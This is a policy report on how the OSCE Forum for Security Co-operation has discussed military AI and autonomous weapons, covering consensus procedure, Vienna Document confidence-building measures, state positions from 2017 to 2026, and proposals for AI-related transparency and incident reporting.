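# Military AI and Emerging Technologies in the OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation

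## How the Forum works and what the Vienna Document requires

The Forum for Security Co-operation (the Forum, or FSC) is the body in which the 57 participating States of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) discuss military security and make joint decisions about it. It meets in Vienna, and its members include the United States, Russia, Ukraine and every EU country. In recent years, states and invited experts have discussed military AI at the Forum, meaning AI for tasks such as navigation, target recognition, intelligence analysis and decision support. They have also discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems. This diplomatic term has no agreed definition, but it refers to weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

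The Forum is also responsible for the Vienna Document 2011, Europe's main agreement on military transparency. It consists of confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). These are agreed steps, such as giving notice of an exercise or admitting inspectors, that let states check each other's military intentions. Some states and experts would like to extend the document to AI-enabled weapons.

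### The Forum, its chair and the consensus rule

A 1992 summit in Helsinki created the Forum, when the OSCE was still a conference, not yet an organization. The Forum ranks below the summits of heads of state or government and the Ministerial Council, where foreign ministers normally meet once a year. The Permanent Council handles regular political consultation and the daily running of the OSCE. The Forum does not answer to the Permanent Council and takes its own decisions on military matters, though the two bodies sometimes meet jointly. That independence was in some doubt in the 2000s, according to Simonet's *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)* (2022), a history sponsored by Austria's mission to the OSCE. In 2005 a panel of senior figures split over whether to turn the Forum into a committee under the Permanent Council.

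The Forum holds plenary meetings on Wednesdays. The chair rotates among the states in French alphabetical order, so Spain (*Espagne*) comes just before Estonia. Each state holds the chair for about four months, from the end of one recess to the end of the next. Three states chair each year, so each of the 57 waits about nineteen years between turns. The outgoing and incoming chairs advise the current one, and the OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation* page calls the three the Troika.

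Every decision needs consensus, which the OSCE's *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". States do not vote, and they do not have to state their approval. Missing a meeting does not count as an objection, so a state that wants to block a decision must attend and object, or object in writing where the procedure allows. Stephanie Liechtenstein's *Decision-making in the OSCE* (2013) traces the principle to the preparatory talks of 1973, before the organization existed.

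### From a topic to a decision

A new subject usually reaches the Forum through the Security Dialogue, an agenda item under which invited speakers present a topic and states respond. The chair picks the topic and the speakers. According to Simonet, the Forum holds about 21 of these dialogues a year.

Spain, as chair, devoted the Security Dialogue on 26 February 2025 to "Responsible military use of new and emerging technologies". The journal of the OSCE's *1099th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2025) lists three presentations, by a specialist in emerging risks from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a researcher from the Austrian National Defence Academy and a Portuguese member of the UN International Law Commission. Nineteen delegations and the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly then spoke. The states next discussed the war in Ukraine under two rival headings, one for Ukraine and its supporters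 and one for Russia. The journal records no decision, and a Security Dialogue creates no commitments.

Suppose one of those delegations had wanted a commitment, such as a duty to announce exercises with autonomous vehicles. Under the rules, any state, group of states or the chair may propose a decision. The sponsor sends a written draft to the chair, who circulates it to everyone. All the states must then have a chance to discuss it, normally in one of the Forum's two working groups, where they negotiate the wording. Formally, Working Group A deals with carrying out existing commitments and Working Group B with developing new ones, but the division isn't strict. Simonet notes that states brought their proposals for modernizing the Vienna Document to Group A. If the draft looks ready, the chair puts it on the draft agenda of a plenary meeting.

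A single state can stop the process at several points, starting with the agenda, which the Forum must agree on at the start of each meeting. In the Permanent Council, the chair settles objections to items that are not standing ones, but the OSCE rules give the Forum's chair no such power. On a plain reading, one objection can hold up a Forum meeting before anyone has spoken. States have disputed how far they can challenge the chair's own choices by objecting to the agenda.

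A state can next block the draft at adoption, where one objection defeats it even if the other 56 states support it. The chair may instead propose a "silence procedure", in which a draft passes unless a state objects by a set deadline. This saves time, but a state that opposes the draft can refuse the procedure when the chair proposes it, or break the silence later with a written objection or just an amendment.

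The rules provide for an "any other business" item under which every state may raise any issue, so a state cannot easily keep a subject from coming up once a meeting is under way. This makes military AI much easier to discuss in the Forum than to reach any agreement on.

If a draft passes, it normally takes effect the same day and needs no approval from a higher body. States can attach written reservations or interpretations. Amending the decision later also requires consensus, so a majority cannot weaken earlier commitments.

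### What the public record contains

Forum meetings are closed to the press and the public, although the chair may let journalists in for guest presentations. The OSCE publishes the official record, called the journal. It gives the time and place, the chair, the agenda, the speakers in each discussion, reference numbers for the statements that delegations circulated, and the text of any decision, but it does not summarize what anyone said.

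The OSCE (2026) explains the Forum's reference numbers in its quarterly list of documents. FSC.JOUR is a journal of the Forum and FSC.DEC is a decision. FSC.DEL is a paper from one or more delegations, and is easy to misread as a decision. It commits only the delegations that submitted it, and they may later change their position.

Some FSC.DEL numbers carry the mark "OSCE+", which appears to mean that the document is distributed to participating States and the OSCE's partner countries but not to the public. This reading is based on how delegations use the mark, because neither the 2006 rules nor the OSCE's key to its codes defines it.

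The Security Dialogue of February 2025 illustrates how much this leaves out. Ten of the nineteen delegations circulated eleven papers. The seven papers from Switzerland, Germany, Türkiye, the Holy See, Estonia, Azerbaijan and France carry the mark. The other four came from the EU, Armenia and Russia, which submitted two. Nine delegations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, spoke without any listed paper. The journal therefore shows that the United States took part in a discussion of military technology that morning, but not what its delegate thought. Some governments publish their own statements, but the resulting record is tilted towards the states that like to publish.

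A delegation can also ask the chair to attach its statement to the journal. One delegation did so on 30 November 2011, at the meeting that reissued the Vienna Document. It said it wanted states to look more closely at "the introduction of new technologies" once the negotiations then under way were over (OSCE, 2011).

Under the rules, the working groups keep no official records, though a chair may write an informal summary. If a state blocked a proposal on military AI in a working group, the journals would not show it, so a lack of recorded objections is poor evidence that nobody objected.

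### What states owe each other under the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document grew out of a Cold War fear that one alliance might use a large exercise as cover for a surprise attack. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for advance notice of exercises with 25,000 or more personnel. States added observers and inspections in Stockholm in 1986, adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990, and reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011.

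The foundation of the Vienna Document is the annual exchange of military information. By 15 December, each state tells the others how it organizes its forces, how many people serve in them and what major weapons they hold, unit by unit. It also reports plans to deploy new major weapons. Separate provisions on defence planning cover budgets and longer-term intentions, and encourage seminars on military doctrine. Around 350 officers and experts attended the February 2021 seminar.

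The Vienna Document has a risk reduction mechanism for crises. A state worried about another state's unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which the other state must give within 48 hours. If the answer does not satisfy the first state, it can call a meeting with the other state, and then one of all participating States. Several states tried this during Russia's build-up near Ukraine in April and December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023). The mechanism leads to talks but cannot force any state to withdraw troops.

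The provisions on contacts are more relaxed. States arrange visits to air bases and encourage exchanges between their armed forces. One provision directly concerns technology, requiring the first state to deploy a new type of major weapon system in the area to demonstrate it to the others within a year.

Exercises have the most detailed rules. States announce the coming year's larger exercises in a calendar by 15 November and give formal notice at least 42 days ahead. They must also invite observers to exercises that reach a somewhat higher threshold. An exercise meets a threshold if it reaches any one of the figures below, which come from the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011).

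| Forces in the exercise | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers (100 mm and above) | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious landing, helicopter landing or parachute assault | 3,000 | 3,500 |

These thresholds are high for modern armies. The OSCE pointed out in a 2010 article, *A new start for the Vienna Document*, that the deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small to require observers. The 2011 edition kept the thresholds, and a 2012 Forum decision only encouraged states to report some smaller exercises voluntarily. Exercises held without warning to the troops involved are also exempt from the 42-day notice requirement; the state gives notice when they begin.

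Verification, meaning checks on whether a state's declarations are true, takes two forms. In an inspection, a foreign team checks an area for notifiable military activity. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, and it may keep the team out of sensitive sites. In an evaluation visit, a team visits a unit and compares it with what the state reported in the annual exchange. The quota is one visit a year for every 60 units reported, up to fifteen. Both quotas run out quickly. The same OSCE article describes a rush to use up the inspections early in the year, after which a country could exercise below the thresholds for months while inspectors had no right to visit.

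States review how the Vienna Document is working once a year at the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting. They can raise complaints and suggest ideas there, but the Forum must approve any change to the text by consensus.

### What the document counts and what it leaves out

The annual exchange covers battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, anti-tank missile launchers mounted on armoured vehicles, artillery of 100 mm and above, armoured bridge-layers, combat aircraft and helicopters. It applies to forces in Europe and Central Asia, so the United States reports on its troops in Germany but not those in Texas.

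The Vienna Document's information exchange covers ground forces and air combat units, including naval aircraft permanently based on land (paragraph 10.5), but not warships. The Arms Control Association describes the document as mainly about ground forces, with air and naval forces covered only when they take part in landings or similar operations, which is roughly right for exercises but not for the information exchange. A naval exercise without a landing requires no notice, whatever its size. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, has suggested adding naval forces.

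Drones have no category of their own. A state could list a large armed drone as a combat aircraft, though it is debatable whether it must. Small quadcopters, loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find something to strike) and light ground robots do not fit any category, so an army could acquire tens of thousands of them without their appearing in its annual return.

The Vienna Document does not mention AI. It requires states to report numbers of vehicles, guns, aircraft and people, all of which an inspector can see, but not the software in their equipment. A tank with automatic target recognition therefore counts the same as a tank without it.

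The document is also politically, not legally, binding. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) confirms that all 57 states have committed themselves to it. However, no parliament had to ratify it and no court can enforce it. The Forum can therefore change the rules without waiting years for ratification, but states can also abandon their commitments more easily, as Russia did in March 2022. The text provides for an update at least every five years, but the 2011 edition is still the latest.

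## What states and experts have said about military AI in the Forum

The Forum has held at least four Security Dialogues on new military technology, in 2017, 2020, 2021 and 2025. These are a small share of all its Security Dialogues. The OSCE's records contain no decision from any of the four, and many delegations have kept their statements private. The published statements come mainly from the EU, Russia and Armenia. Between 2017 and 2025, Russia chaired one such discussion and later opposed another.

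### The dialogues of 2017 and 2020

Russia held the chair during the first dialogue, on 31 May 2017. The OSCE's *854ª sesión plenaria del Foro* (2017), a Spanish-language journal, lists a Russian diplomat as chair a week earlier, and the chair changes only at a recess. Russia therefore presumably chose the subject, "Impact of Scientific and Technological Progress on Security and Arms Control", and the two speakers listed in the OSCE's *May 2017 Plenary Meetings of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2017).

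One of them, Frank Grütter, headed the security policy division of Switzerland's foreign ministry. According to the OSCE (2017), Grütter raised the issue of lethal autonomous weapons and said that governments had little idea how AI and robotics would change warfare. Grütter suggested a legal duty to check new weapons against international law, and a dialogue that included scientists, companies and civil society. The other speaker, Philip Griffiths, ran the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. Griffiths argued for export controls and said AI was one of the areas where members were trying to keep up.

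Both speakers praised the OSCE's experience in arms control, but their main remedies were weapons reviews, which each state conducts itself, and export controls, which states coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement. These remedies did not depend on the OSCE's experience and left the Forum little to negotiate.

Germany, as chair, returned to the subject on 23 September 2020 with a dialogue on "Current trends in the development of military technology". The speakers were Germany's deputy commissioner for disarmament, Ambassador Bohn, and Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Both papers carry the OSCE+ mark in the OSCE's *955th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2020). The EU, the United States, Switzerland, Canada, the United Kingdom and Russia then spoke, but only the EU's text is public. Russia had two statements on Ukraine attached to that day's journal, but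 none on technology.

The European Union's *EU Statement on new technologies* (2020) put AI first on a list that also included quantum computing, biotechnology, missiles, cyberspace and outer space. The EU welcomed progress in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which works in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It also asked for a substantially modernized Vienna Document but did not explain what the document should require for AI. It saw value in voluntary briefings at the Forum, as long as they did not replace mandatory reporting, and warned against hampering legitimate research.

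### New generation warfare, May 2021

Armenia chaired the next dialogue, on 12 May 2021, six months after a 44-day war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh in which drones had played a large part. The dialogue, titled "Challenges of the new generation warfare", covered what the OSCE (2021) described as non-nuclear and "contactless" warfare with high-precision weapons. Colonel Zhirayr Amirkhanyan of Armenia's defence ministry told the meeting that arms control should aim to manage the disruptive effects of such weapons on international security. The other two speakers were outside researchers.

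Sarah Grand-Clément of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research argued that technology has always shaped conventional weapons, but that the pace and scale of change were new and private companies were driving much of it. Her slides, *Emerging technologies and conventional weapons* (2021), also list lower barriers to access among the main changes. They present autonomy as a sliding scale, on which a system needs less and less human input, and give missile defences and robotic swarms as examples. This view is hard to reconcile with the Vienna Document's fixed categories, because a scale has no obvious point at which a weapon becomes autonomous enough to report.

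Tobias Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, made the most developed case for a role for the OSCE. Vestner (2021), in *The OSCE's Potential to Reduce Uncertainty regarding the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, began by observing that major powers were investing heavily in military AI, but nobody could tell whether armies would be able to use it lawfully, how much human control was appropriate, or what the strategic effects would be. AI might speed up decisions so much that political leaders had no time to de-escalate. AI without legal and ethical limits might also outperform AI with them, which would give states that had such limits a reason to drop them.

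Vestner expected states to settle the legal and ethical questions at home before negotiating internationally, and conceded that CSBMs were hard to design before anyone understood AI's effects. In the meantime, states could use the OSCE to tell each other which tasks they gave to AI and under what conditions, how it fitted into their command structures, and what they did to ensure human control and proper data. Vestner thought the OSCE had better tools for reducing this kind of uncertainty than any other international or regional organization.

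The proposal is realistic because it needs no new rules and no agreed definition of LAWS. Its weakness is that states would describe their own practice, and the outline includes no way to check their accounts.

The United States raised the problem of verification at the same meeting, in a statement included in the OSCE's *975e séance plénière du Forum* (2021), the French version of the journal. The American delegation argued that the features that make new technologies worrying often make them hard to control too, and that a small drone, for example, is easy to hide. CSBMs build confidence only if the information is accurate, so limits that nobody can verify well enough do not suit traditional arms control. Briefings on a technology or demonstrations of it might work better. Demonstrations would have extended a practice the Vienna Document already requires for new major weapons.

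The United States also wanted to negotiate an update of the Vienna Document before the end of 2021. It admitted that this modest step would not solve the problems of new generation warfare, and said that some technologies might be better discussed bilaterally or in another forum.

Russia called the topic relevant and worthy of the Forum's attention. It said it had used robotic and uncrewed systems successfully in Syria, making its weapons more effective and keeping casualties down. It was also ready to discuss controls on hypersonic weapons with other states, and noted that it had already brought its Avangard missile system under its strategic arms treaty with the United States. On LAWS, however, Russia considered the Geneva expert group the ideal place for discussion, a position it held before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It accepted that people must keep control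 of machines, but wanted each state to decide how.

The European Union's *EU Statement on challenges of new generation warfare* (2021) thanked Armenia for another opportunity to discuss the question and repeated much of the opening of the EU's 2020 statement. Armenia used its statement mainly to accuse Azerbaijan of war crimes and listed the drones Azerbaijan had bought, including the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition. Azerbaijan and Türkiye also spoke, but their papers are marked OSCE+, so the public can read only Armenia's side of that argument.

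A month later, the OSCE and a Hamburg research institute held an online "Security Chat" on arms control and new technologies for more than 250 participants. According to the OSCE's *Dialogue and engagement needed for addressing security threats and new technologies* (2021), the researcher Maaike Verbruggen discussed ways to regulate and validate military AI and encouraged states to work on them together.

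AI came up again on 19 June 2024 at a side event of the Forum's chair and Troika on open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. In the European External Action Service's *FSC Chairpersonship and Troika Side Event* (2024), the EU said that AI could help analysts work through huge amounts of data but also help spread disinformation that misleads them. The EU wanted the Forum to continue the discussion.

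### Responsible use, February 2025

The Spanish chair's dialogue of 26 February 2025 dealt with military AI more directly than any earlier one. Spain had sent delegations guiding questions, including one about which principles should govern the "responsible" military use of new technologies. The word "responsible" became the main point of dispute. The three invited experts were Jean-Marc Rickli, Gustav Gressel and Patrícia Galvão Teles. The OSCE journal lists no papers from them, so their arguments are not on the public record. The arguments of seven delegations are also not public, because their papers are restricted.

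The *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) first connected the subject to the OSCE Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security, a 1994 agreement on how states control and use their armed forces. Paragraph 34 of the Code requires states to equip their forces in ways consistent with international law, and paragraph 24 requires them to guard against the accidental or unauthorized use of military means. The EU spoke for its 27 members, and eleven other states, including Ukraine, Norway and Georgia, aligned themselves with the statement, bringing the total to 38 of the 57 participating States.

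The Code is older than these weapons, but its wording is broad. If a drone's software mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle and attacked it, one could reasonably call that accidental use, though the EU did not describe such a case. The two paragraphs gave the EU a reason to discuss AI in the Forum because every participating State has already accepted them.

The EU supported the two-tier approach to LAWS. States would commit not to develop, produce or use weapons that cannot comply with international law, particularly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. They would regulate other weapons with autonomous features to make sure these comply. People would have to make the decisions about using force, keep control over the systems they use and remain accountable throughout a weapon's life cycle. The EU also warned that the shortage of women in programming and AI research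 could introduce gender bias into algorithms.

Russia objected to holding the discussion at all. In *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*, Zhdanova (2025), acting head of the Russian delegation, said the subject had "absolutely no relevance" for the Forum. She argued that the Geneva expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament, were already dealing with it. The OSCE, she said, lacked the expertise and would undermine their work by taking up the subject.

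The argument about expertise is not very convincing. The chair can invite specialists, as Spain had just done, and in 2021 Russia had praised the invited speakers for their contribution to the wider debate. Russia's concern about duplication is more serious, because a second set of principles could complicate negotiations in Geneva. But the Geneva group's mandate covers LAWS, while armies also use AI for intelligence analysis and planning.

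Zhdanova suspected "certain European countries" of wanting to use the Forum to impose principles of responsible use and so decide the direction of the Geneva talks in advance. She criticized a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons that 27 countries had endorsed in Paris two weeks earlier, calling it divisive and unrepresentative. The EU had just praised the declaration and told the Forum that states should "collectively" establish principles, norms and regulations. Russia's suspicion therefore had some basis, but the EU did not ask the Forum to adopt anything. It supported talks on principles "in relevant fora", without saying whether the Forum was one of them.

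Russia maintained that existing international law applies in full to autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. Zhdanova saw no compelling reason for new bans or restrictions, and opposed making "responsible use" the only basis for future regulation. She wanted states to agree first on a definition of AI weapons, arguing that working models of LAWS did not exist and that their basic characteristics were still uncertain. Russia had been more confident about the term in 2021, when it explained it as weapons able to attack targets without human intervention. Zhdanova also said that any discussion should cover the advantages of AI weapons, because they can outperform human operators and make fewer mistakes.

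The EU and Russia agree that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must keep control of them, but they disagree about who decides what control requires. The EU wants common rules, including a ban on some systems, whereas Russia leaves the "forms and methods" of control to each state. Under Russia's approach, one army could claim human control because an operator approves every strike, and another because a commander chose the area and the type of target in advance.

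Much of the argument about Ukraine that morning had little to do with AI. The EU said that Russia was using new technologies in an illegal war. Zhdanova denied any irresponsible use and accused Ukraine of deliberately killing civilians with drones, 98 of them by her count in the first half of 2024. As her main evidence of intent, she said the operators could see their targets clearly on high-resolution screens. If so, people were choosing the targets, and her accusation was about their conduct rather than autonomous weapons.

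Russia thought one discussion for purposes of "enlightenment" was enough. Zhdanova warned that any attempt to put the topic back on the Forum's agenda would "have no chance of gaining consensus". Russia could try to carry out this threat alone by objecting to the agenda, but that day it let the dialogue go ahead and took part.

Armenia took the opposite view and wanted such subjects to stay high on the Forum's agenda. The Delegation of Armenia (2025) agreed with Russia that existing law applies to AI-enabled weapons, but left open the possibility of new law and counted human rights law among the rules that apply. It held that responsibility and accountability can never pass to machines. It also made a point missing from the EU's statement, that states should not transfer military AI, including autonomous weapons, if there is reasonable concern that someone may use it for grave breaches of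 humanitarian law or serious human rights violations.

Armenia based this on its experience of the 2020 war and described the drones and loitering munitions used against it as autonomous weapons systems. That stretches the term, because crews fly some of these aircraft, such as the TB2, by remote control. Armenia has since kept to its general position. In February 2026, Foreign Minister Ararat Mirzoyan told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that states should restrict LAWS that cannot reliably comply with humanitarian law, as Alpha News' *Armenia places strong emphasis on responsibility of states in international transfer* (2026) reported.

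### Whether the Forum has returned to the subject

Armenia raised the subject again at the closing session of Spain's term in April 2025, calling for more work on legal reviews of weapons, ethical standards and oversight (Delegation of Armenia, 2025). There is no public sign that the Forum has held another dialogue on AI, drones or new military technology since February 2025, though the evidence is better for some chairs' terms than for others.

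The evidence is firmest for France and Georgia. The European Union's *EU Statement on the Closing Session of the French FSC Chairpersonship* (2026) lists the four dialogues France held in early 2026, which covered wounded soldiers and veterans, women in the armed forces, prisoners of war, and a regional arms control agreement that came out of the Bosnian peace settlement. Georgia, which chaired next, held three, on compliance with the Code of Conduct, the effects of war on women and girls, and human rights violations in conflict. According to the OSCE (2026), the Forum and the Permanent Council also met jointly during Georgia's term to discuss recent aerial attacks in the war against Ukraine and a violation of Romania's airspace in May 2026. The OSCE's account of these joint meetings mentions neither drones nor AI.

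The record is less complete for the Estonian and Finnish terms in 2025. The OSCE's *1110th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2025) records an Estonian dialogue on women in defence, and the agenda in the OSCE's *1108th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* contains only the war in Ukraine and a Russian-led exercise. The OSCE reported that Finland's priorities included civil-military co-operation and sexual violence in war, but not technology. Finland's dialogue of 15 October 2025 was about resilience, as the title of Zhdanova's *Statement by Head of the Russian Delegation to the Vienna Negotiations* (2025) for that day shows. These sources cover only a handful of meetings from the two terms, so they do not rule out a technology dialogue at another one.

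The United Kingdom has chaired the Forum since September 2026. In *Strengthening European security*, the UK minister for Europe, Wood (2026), set out priorities centred on Ukraine, dialogue and managing security risks. In early December, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Norway asked the Forum to map politico-military risks, develop voluntary measures and report proposals to the participating States during 2027. They did so partly because technological change makes it harder to stop military incidents from escalating, according to EconoTimes' *Switzerland, United Kingdom and Norway Ask OSCE Forum to Map Politico-Military Risks* (2026).

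Russia's warning may have discouraged chairs from trying again, but nothing in the public record shows that any of them tried and failed. The chairs had other priorities, mostly connected with the war.

### Russia's position in 2026

Russia explained its views at greater length in a paper for UN consultations on military AI in June 2026. The Russian Federation (2026) does not object to a worldwide dialogue, as long as governments lead it and decide by consensus. It considers the UN Disarmament Commission ideal for military AI in general and wants the Geneva expert group to continue after its current mandate ends in 2026. It rejects the objection that the Geneva group deals only with LAWS, claiming that the group's discussions already cover military AI more broadly.

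The paper goes further than Zhdanova did in rejecting "responsible" use. Russia asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria, and suspects that leading countries would write the standards to hold back others. Those questions are fair for any principle without an agreed test. But Russia also objects to discussing reliability, explainability and traceability because it considers them subjective and non-legal. Elsewhere in the paper, it lists greater reliability as a way to keep human control, along with limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to switch a system off.

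Russia does accept transparency and confidence-building measures as a topic for the UN. In its view, states could exchange information about military AI, but "exclusively on a voluntary basis". It is also open to states sharing good practice on legal reviews of new weapons. These exchanges would resemble the ones Vestner proposed for the OSCE in 2021. The measures that Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Norway want from the Forum would also be voluntary.

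Where to discuss military AI remains the obstacle. Russia argues that regional initiatives on the subject involve too few states, risk splitting up the work and cannot serve as a basis for future talks. It does not name the OSCE, but the argument would apply to any measure from the Forum. Russia even considers "promoting continued regional dialogue" an inappropriate topic for the UN consultations.

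## Proposals to apply the Vienna Document to AI-enabled weapons

Researchers have suggested more specific measures for military AI than any delegation has in its published statements to the Forum. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) offers the fullest set. Nicolò Miotto works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre but wrote the article in a personal capacity. Because of the war in Ukraine, he does not expect states to amend the Vienna Document for AI soon. He wants them to apply familiar procedures to AI voluntarily, which a state could begin to do without a Forum decision.

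### What states would tell each other

Miotto takes his main measures from the Vienna Document's chapters on defence planning, risk reduction and contacts. He leaves out the rules on observing exercises, which he thinks states would find too intrusive in this field.

| Measure | What a state would disclose | Who would receive it | What the others would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence planning (Chapter II) | Spending on military AI, research, AI-equipped weapons and the doctrine for using them | All participating States, which may ask questions | How large a role the state expects AI to play in its forces |
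| Hazardous incidents (Chapter III) | Its part in an incident and what went wrong | All participating States; an affected state may ask for more | Whether the state calls the incident an accident |
| Demonstrations (Chapter IV) | A new AI-equipped weapon at work, without its code or training data | Representatives of all participating States | What the weapon can do in conditions the host has chosen |
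| Shared record of incidents | The place, the type of weapon and the kind of failure | Participating States, for example through the OSCE Communications Network | Which failures keep happening |

Chapter II already covers states' plans for training, equipment and doctrine, and their estimates of research spending if they have them. Details on AI would fit easily into these reports, but the budget figures might not mean much. An army that buys a vehicle with navigation software pays one price for both, and the share counted as AI spending depends on the accounting method.

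Knowing a state's doctrine would be more useful to its neighbours. In *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Egel (2021) gives the example of a rule that autonomous systems may select structures as targets but not individuals. Other states could question such a rule at the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting or at the seminar on military doctrine. Miotto considers the seminar particularly suitable because chiefs of defence attend it.

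For demonstrations, Miotto imagines an armoured vehicle that plans its own route and adjusts it on the way. The host would show it driving and explain what it does better than older models. States have a motive to do this because a successful demonstration also impresses adversaries. However, the existing duty to hold demonstrations covers only new types of major weapon system, and AI can also be added to existing systems as an upgrade. If an army puts target recognition software into a tank that it showed to foreign officers ten years ago, it is unclear whether the tank counts as a new type, and Miotto does not say which upgrades he would count.

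The shared record would use the Communications Network or something similar. The OSCE describes the network as a secure channel between governments. Elsewhere, Miotto doubts that states will publish "system cards", documents that explain what an AI model is for and where it fails, because no army wants to tell an adversary about its weaknesses. The shared record might have the same problem, since an entry reporting that a weapon had misidentified its target would reveal a weakness. States would probably be more willing to record incidents that their neighbours had already noticed.

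### A drone strays across a border

Miotto's main example is an AI-navigated drone that malfunctions while gathering intelligence near a border and flies into a rival's airspace.

State A flies an unarmed surveillance drone along its side of the border with state B. When jamming cuts off the satellite signal, the navigation software switches to camera images of the ground, mistakes one river valley for another and turns the drone towards B. B's radar operators see a military aircraft heading inland. They cannot tell whether it is armed, whether anyone is steering it or whether more will follow, and B's commanders have a few minutes to decide whether to shoot it down.

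A's crew realizes that the drone is off course. Under the Vienna Document, each state has a point of contact for hazardous incidents. A's point of contact tells B that the drone belongs to A, carries no weapons, went off course at 10.40 and no longer responds to commands. A should also inform the other participating States. If A says too little or nothing, B can request clarification.

B compares the message with its own radar track. If the drone crashes, B can also examine the wreckage for weapons. Once A's engineers have found the cause, the two states can discuss the incident at the Forum or the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting, and A can add it to the shared record.

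The procedure might be too slow for the first decision, because B has only minutes and the Vienna Document calls for a prompt answer about such incidents without setting a deadline in hours. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, notes that states handle incidents in real time mainly through bilateral channels, if at all, and sees a larger role for the OSCE in military contacts and professional debriefings. For A and B, the message would probably do more to prevent retaliation the next day than to save the drone.

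B must also believe the message. In September 2022 a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a malfunction, but according to Graef, intercepted communications suggest that the pilot fired deliberately after an ambiguous command from the ground. A state that wanted to test B's air defences could likewise blame its navigation software, and B could not check what the software had done.

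A stray drone would arouse more suspicion now than a few years ago. The International Institute for Strategic Studies has examined 144 drone incidents in more than a dozen European countries since the end of 2024, including sightings over air bases, according to European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026). The institute attributes surveillance flights to Russia. Miotto's procedure works best when a state admits the drone is its own. If no state does, B has no obvious state to ask. The shared record could still help somewhat by showing whether the drone was one of several lost over air bases, which would make an accident less plausible.

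### What inspectors cannot see

Evaluation visits work well for tanks, because a tank is large and a state cannot easily produce or hide a hundred of them overnight.

A software update can change how a weapon operates without changing how it looks. For example, a unit might have 40 armed ground robots with two modes. In one, a robot fires only after an operator approves the shot, while in the other it fires by itself unless an operator stops it in time. An inspector would count 40 robots in either case. The unit could demonstrate the first mode on Monday and switch to the second with an update on Tuesday, and the robots would look the same at the next inspection.

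Inspectors could not tell from the code alone how a machine learning system would react to an unfamiliar scene, because its behaviour depends heavily on what it learned in training. Egel points out that self-driving cars have crashed after changes in their surroundings that looked minor to people, and war changes the surroundings far more. Miotto cites research that questions whether anyone can test military AI well enough to confirm that it behaves as its designers intended. If the developers cannot confirm this, a foreign officer on a short visit is unlikely to.

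Favaro (2022), in *Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability*, an Atlantic Council memo, adds that AI is harder to count than the intercontinental missiles that arms control treaties limit. A treaty can cap the number of missiles, but AI has no obvious unit to count.

### An exercise built around drones

A simpler problem is that the thresholds for announcing exercises count soldiers and heavy weapons but not small drones. In a hypothetical exercise, an army uses 2,500 troops, 40 tanks, 100 armoured combat vehicles, 60 artillery pieces and 8,000 small attack drones. Its software allows one operator to direct 20 drones, so 400 of the troops can fly all of them at once. The army would not have to notify anyone under the Vienna Document, because its troops and heavy weapons are far below the thresholds. An exercise with 9,000 infantry alone would require 42 days' notice.

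The exercise stays below the threshold because autonomy lets one operator control several drones. If each drone needed its own operator, the army would have to bring 8,000 operators instead of 400, and the exercise would grow to 10,100 troops and require notice. Better software can therefore take an exercise below the threshold without making it less powerful.

No public case matches this illustration, but small drone units have done well against larger forces in exercises. The *Kyiv Independent* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a team of Ukrainian drone operators inflicted heavy mock losses on NATO troops at the Hedgehog 2025 exercise in Estonia. Estonian officials privately play down the result.

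States can also cite a threshold as an excuse for not giving notice of an exercise. Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told other states that its exercise involved too few troops and major weapons to require notice, according to the UK government's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*.

The obvious remedies are to lower the thresholds and add a separate one for drones. In *Back to the Future?*, Schaller (2018) recommended lowering the thresholds considerably and adding drones to the weapons the Vienna Document covers. Schaller also wanted to drop the condition that an exercise be under a single operational command, which lets states split a large exercise into several small ones. Graef considers the existing thresholds less of a problem than they used to be, because exercises have grown again, and worries more about exercises that several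 countries share. But an exercise like the one above could still involve few troops, however large conventional exercises become.

A drone threshold would need to define which drones count. If every quadcopter counted, routine training might require notice, but if only large aircraft did, the exercise described above would still not require it.

### Hardware and purpose instead of code

Miotto would address the verification problem by asking states only to explain the purpose of their AI-enabled deployments, which they can do without revealing the code, the algorithm or the training data. He argues that if a state sends AI-navigated drones to a border, its neighbours will care more about why the drones are there than about how well the software works.

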